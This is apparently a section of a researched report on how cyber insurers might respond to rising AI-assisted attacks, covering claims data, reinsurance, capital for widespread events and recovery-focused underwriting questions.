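Coalition warned in November that AI attacks could increase claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud became more frequent (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). Some claims data support this warning. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on anonymised claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that claims for business email compromise became 30 percent more frequent in late 2025 and continued to rise in 2026, while the frequency of all claims was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025.

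This is better evidence about fraud than about recovery from an intrusion. Email compromise and payment fraud made up 58 percent of claims in Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report*, so a 30 percent rise in email compromise alone would raise total claims by at most 17 percent.

CyberCube's framework sorts AI losses into six families: legal trouble over a model's design, bad output, bad decisions, physical harm, adversarial exploitation, and failures in the AI supply chain. It sets these families against 11 types of insurance policy in a grid, but leaves every square blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). The framework is useful as a checklist, but it has no loss figures, so an insurer can't use it to decide whether its premiums are too low.

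The October surge appears in the records of at least one broker, Marsh. Its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A Marsh executive attributed "a significant number" to AI but gave no figure. Many reported incidents never become claims, and two fortnights are a small sample.

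| Organisation | Basis for its view | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Its own analysts' reports | Credit ratings, and risk models for insurers |
| Coalition | Its customers' claims | Cyber insurance and security monitoring |
| CyberCube | Past incidents, sorted by type | Risk models for insurers |
| Marsh | Incidents its clients report | Insurance broking and advice |
| Swiss Re | Its own market data | Reinsurance |

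All five stand to gain if customers worry more about AI attacks, though their figures could still be accurate. Coalition's are particularly useful because they include findings that don't support its warnings, such as the fall in its average claim.

Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January. *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* (Green, 2026) reported in November that prices for reinsurance in general faced cuts of at least 10 percent. No prices for cyber reinsurance in January 2027 appear to be public yet. In September, before the surge, *AI uncertainty isn’t fuelling cyber reinsurance demand just yet* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reported that worry about AI had not led insurers to spend much more on cyber reinsurance. They were instead moving money into non-proportional reinsurance, which pays only once losses pass an agreed amount and so suits a rare event that strikes 200 customers.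 The research firm GlobalData expects worldwide cyber premiums to grow by 6.9 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in 2027, Insurance Journal reports, but total premiums can grow even if prices fall.

### Raising prices now

Insurers have to set prices before they know what claims will cost. A policy sold in December 2026 covers attacks until December 2027, and the victim of a late attack may not know its full loss until well into 2028. If claims have already become 60 percent more frequent, the insurer with 1,000 policies is undercharging by $4.8 million a year while it waits for proof of the increase before raising premiums.

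The evidence that attackers' costs have fallen is also fairly direct. Rosanes argues that Anthropic's September report on the misuse of its models now documents the fall with actual cases. The ShinyHunters affiliate, for instance, went from first access to bulk theft at one target in as little as two or three hours. An insurer can expect more attacks when each one is cheaper, without waiting for a finished claims study.

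Some of the other evidence for repricing is weaker. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) argues that the US market is pricing as if threats were stable, and cites a forecast by the security company SentinelOne that average premiums would fall another 11 percent in 2026. Swiss Re later estimated a fall of 5 percent, which suggests that forecast was too steep. Allianz's finding about hidden AI losses is a better argument, but it applies mainly to insurers that want to know the cause, because a 60 percent rise in claims would show up in an insurer's totals even if nobody had labelled them as AI losses.

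### Waiting for claims data

The argument for waiting is based on what insurers have paid so far. *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, by S&P Global Ratings, reports that the sector remained broadly profitable after more than two years of falling rates. Insurers and brokers told Dyson (2026) in July that prices still covered the risks, although average UK rates had fallen by 7 percent. Altman, who wants insurers to re-examine their models, called agentic ransomware "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

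Better defences could also cancel out much of the threat. Coalition's working assumption is that defensive AI can close most of the gap that models like Mythos open, if companies adopt it aggressively and widely. An insurer that raises its prices because of a threat that then fades will have lost customers for nothing. The customers it loses may also be its safest ones, because companies with good security can easily get a cheaper quote elsewhere, while those with poor security may have to stay.

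Nearly all of this evidence predates October 2026, which is an obvious weakness, but some insurers may soon have better data. At its 2025 claim rate of 1.54 percent, an insurer with 110,000 policyholders would get about 141 claims a month, and chance alone would rarely take that above 170. A 60 percent rise would take it to about 226. A large insurer should know within a month or two whether the surge has increased its claims, provided customers report promptly. An insurer with 1,000 policies gets one or two claims a month and might need most of a year to tell. Insurers of any size will need longer to see changes in the cost per claim, because the bills for a serious recovery arrive over many months.

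### Holding more capital for shared events

An insurer could also keep its average premiums the same but prepare for a larger event that hits many policyholders at once. This makes sense if agents haven't clearly made the typical recovery more expensive but have made it easier to attack hundreds of companies in the same week. Ransomware has developed into attacks that can affect many organisations at once, according to a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements. Claims from ordinary years can't show how large the losses from such an event would be, so an insurer that relies on them will find out only when it is too late to raise the money.

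The insurer can avoid holding all of the capital itself by buying reinsurance, which may be sensible while prices are falling. It can also issue a catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Coalition notes that Beazley, AXIS and Hannover Re have issued such bonds for cyber risks. The market could also split cover in two, which Coalition describes as one of three plausible futures. Ordinary policies would still pay for fraud and single intrusions, while losses from widespread events would move to separate low limits, specialist insurers or a government scheme.

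Each of these options costs somebody money. In the earlier example, the extra capital cost $7,440 per policy, so if an insurer held it without raising premiums, its owners would earn a much lower return. Separate limits keep premiums down by leaving more of the loss with the victims. The wholesaler might discover that its policy pays $1 million if criminals attack it alone but only $250,000 if they attack everyone who uses the same software.

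Claim counts for the winter of 2026–27 will do the most to settle whether insurers should raise prices or wait. If the October rise has faded, the case for waiting will be much stronger. If it has continued, insurers will still need to know whether the new claims are for frauds, small intrusions or long closures before they can decide how much to charge. To estimate how much capital a shared event requires, modellers need separate data on how many companies a single campaign reaches before those companies install a fix, and on whether that number has grown since attackers began using agents. Researchers could measure this for each major flaw without knowing what any victim paid.

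### What an underwriter could ask for

Underwriters usually decide whether to insure a company, and at what price, from a questionnaire the company fills in once a year. The questions often concern keeping intruders out, and Sanjose (2026) reports in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that they lag behind the way ransomware now gets in. Four questions about recovery would go out of date more slowly, because recovery takes much the same work however the intruder entered.

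| Measure | Proof to ask for | Cost it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke all credentials | Result of a timed drill that includes service accounts and signing keys | Repeat intrusions, downtime |
| Tested rebuild time | Date and length of the last full restoration of a main application | Downtime, rebuilding |
| Retained responder | Contract with a guaranteed response time | Waiting for help |
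| Forensic model ready to run | A test on real malicious code, on hardware the company or its responder controls | Investigation |

The proof matters because people tend to be optimistic when they fill in forms. Laux and colleagues warn that even well-intentioned answers about a company's use of AI are likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that an outside scan can reveal which AI model a company uses but not what it uses it for. Such a scan also can't measure how long a rebuild would take. Coalition, which sells continuous monitoring, argues that insurers should use it in place of the yearly questionnaire. Monitoring would catch newly exposed systems, but it would not be a substitute for a drill.

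The evidence that these measures reduce losses is mostly indirect. It is strongest for a tested rebuild time, because downtime is often the largest cost and most victims in Cohesity's survey took longer to recover than they had planned. An underwriter should give much less credit for an untested plan.

Revoking credentials quickly helps only if the company revokes all of them, as Cloudflare found in 2023. An underwriter who asked only how long revocation takes would favor a company that revoked 990 of its 1,000 credentials in an hour over one that revoked all 1,000 in a day. A better question is how the company knows that its list of credentials is complete.

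A retained responder helps less in a month like October 2026, when many clients call at once. If 200 of an insurer's customers have retained the same firm, that firm is a single point of failure. The insurer should therefore ask each customer which firm it has retained and count how many customers depend on each one.

Most of the evidence for keeping a forensic model ready is Hugging Face's own estimate of the time it saved. For most companies, the investigation is a small part of the total cost, so the main benefit would be reopening sooner.

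The $1.93 million saving that IBM found among heavy users of security AI is weak support for any of the four. The Casualty Actuarial Society's article suggests that measures of resilience may become more important in pricing, but it doesn't report this as a result.

An insurer could test the measures itself by offering a free recovery drill to a randomly chosen half of its new customers and comparing the two groups' later claims. Choosing at random would keep the comparison from being skewed by well-run companies, which are more likely to hold drills. If one company in 500 suffers a serious intrusion each year, 10,000 customers would produce only about ten such claims a year in each group, so several insurers would probably have to pool their results.

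Even an effective measure may justify only a small discount. With the preparation described earlier, the furniture maker's insurer would pay about $574,000 for the agent intrusion instead of $975,000, a saving of $401,000. If the yearly chance of such an intrusion is one in 500, that saving is worth about $800 a year to the insurer, while the preparation might cost the company $50,000. Such a small discount is unlikely to persuade anyone to automate their rebuilds. An insurer that wants prepared customers would probably do better to require an annual restoration test as a condition of cover, since the test might take two people a day.
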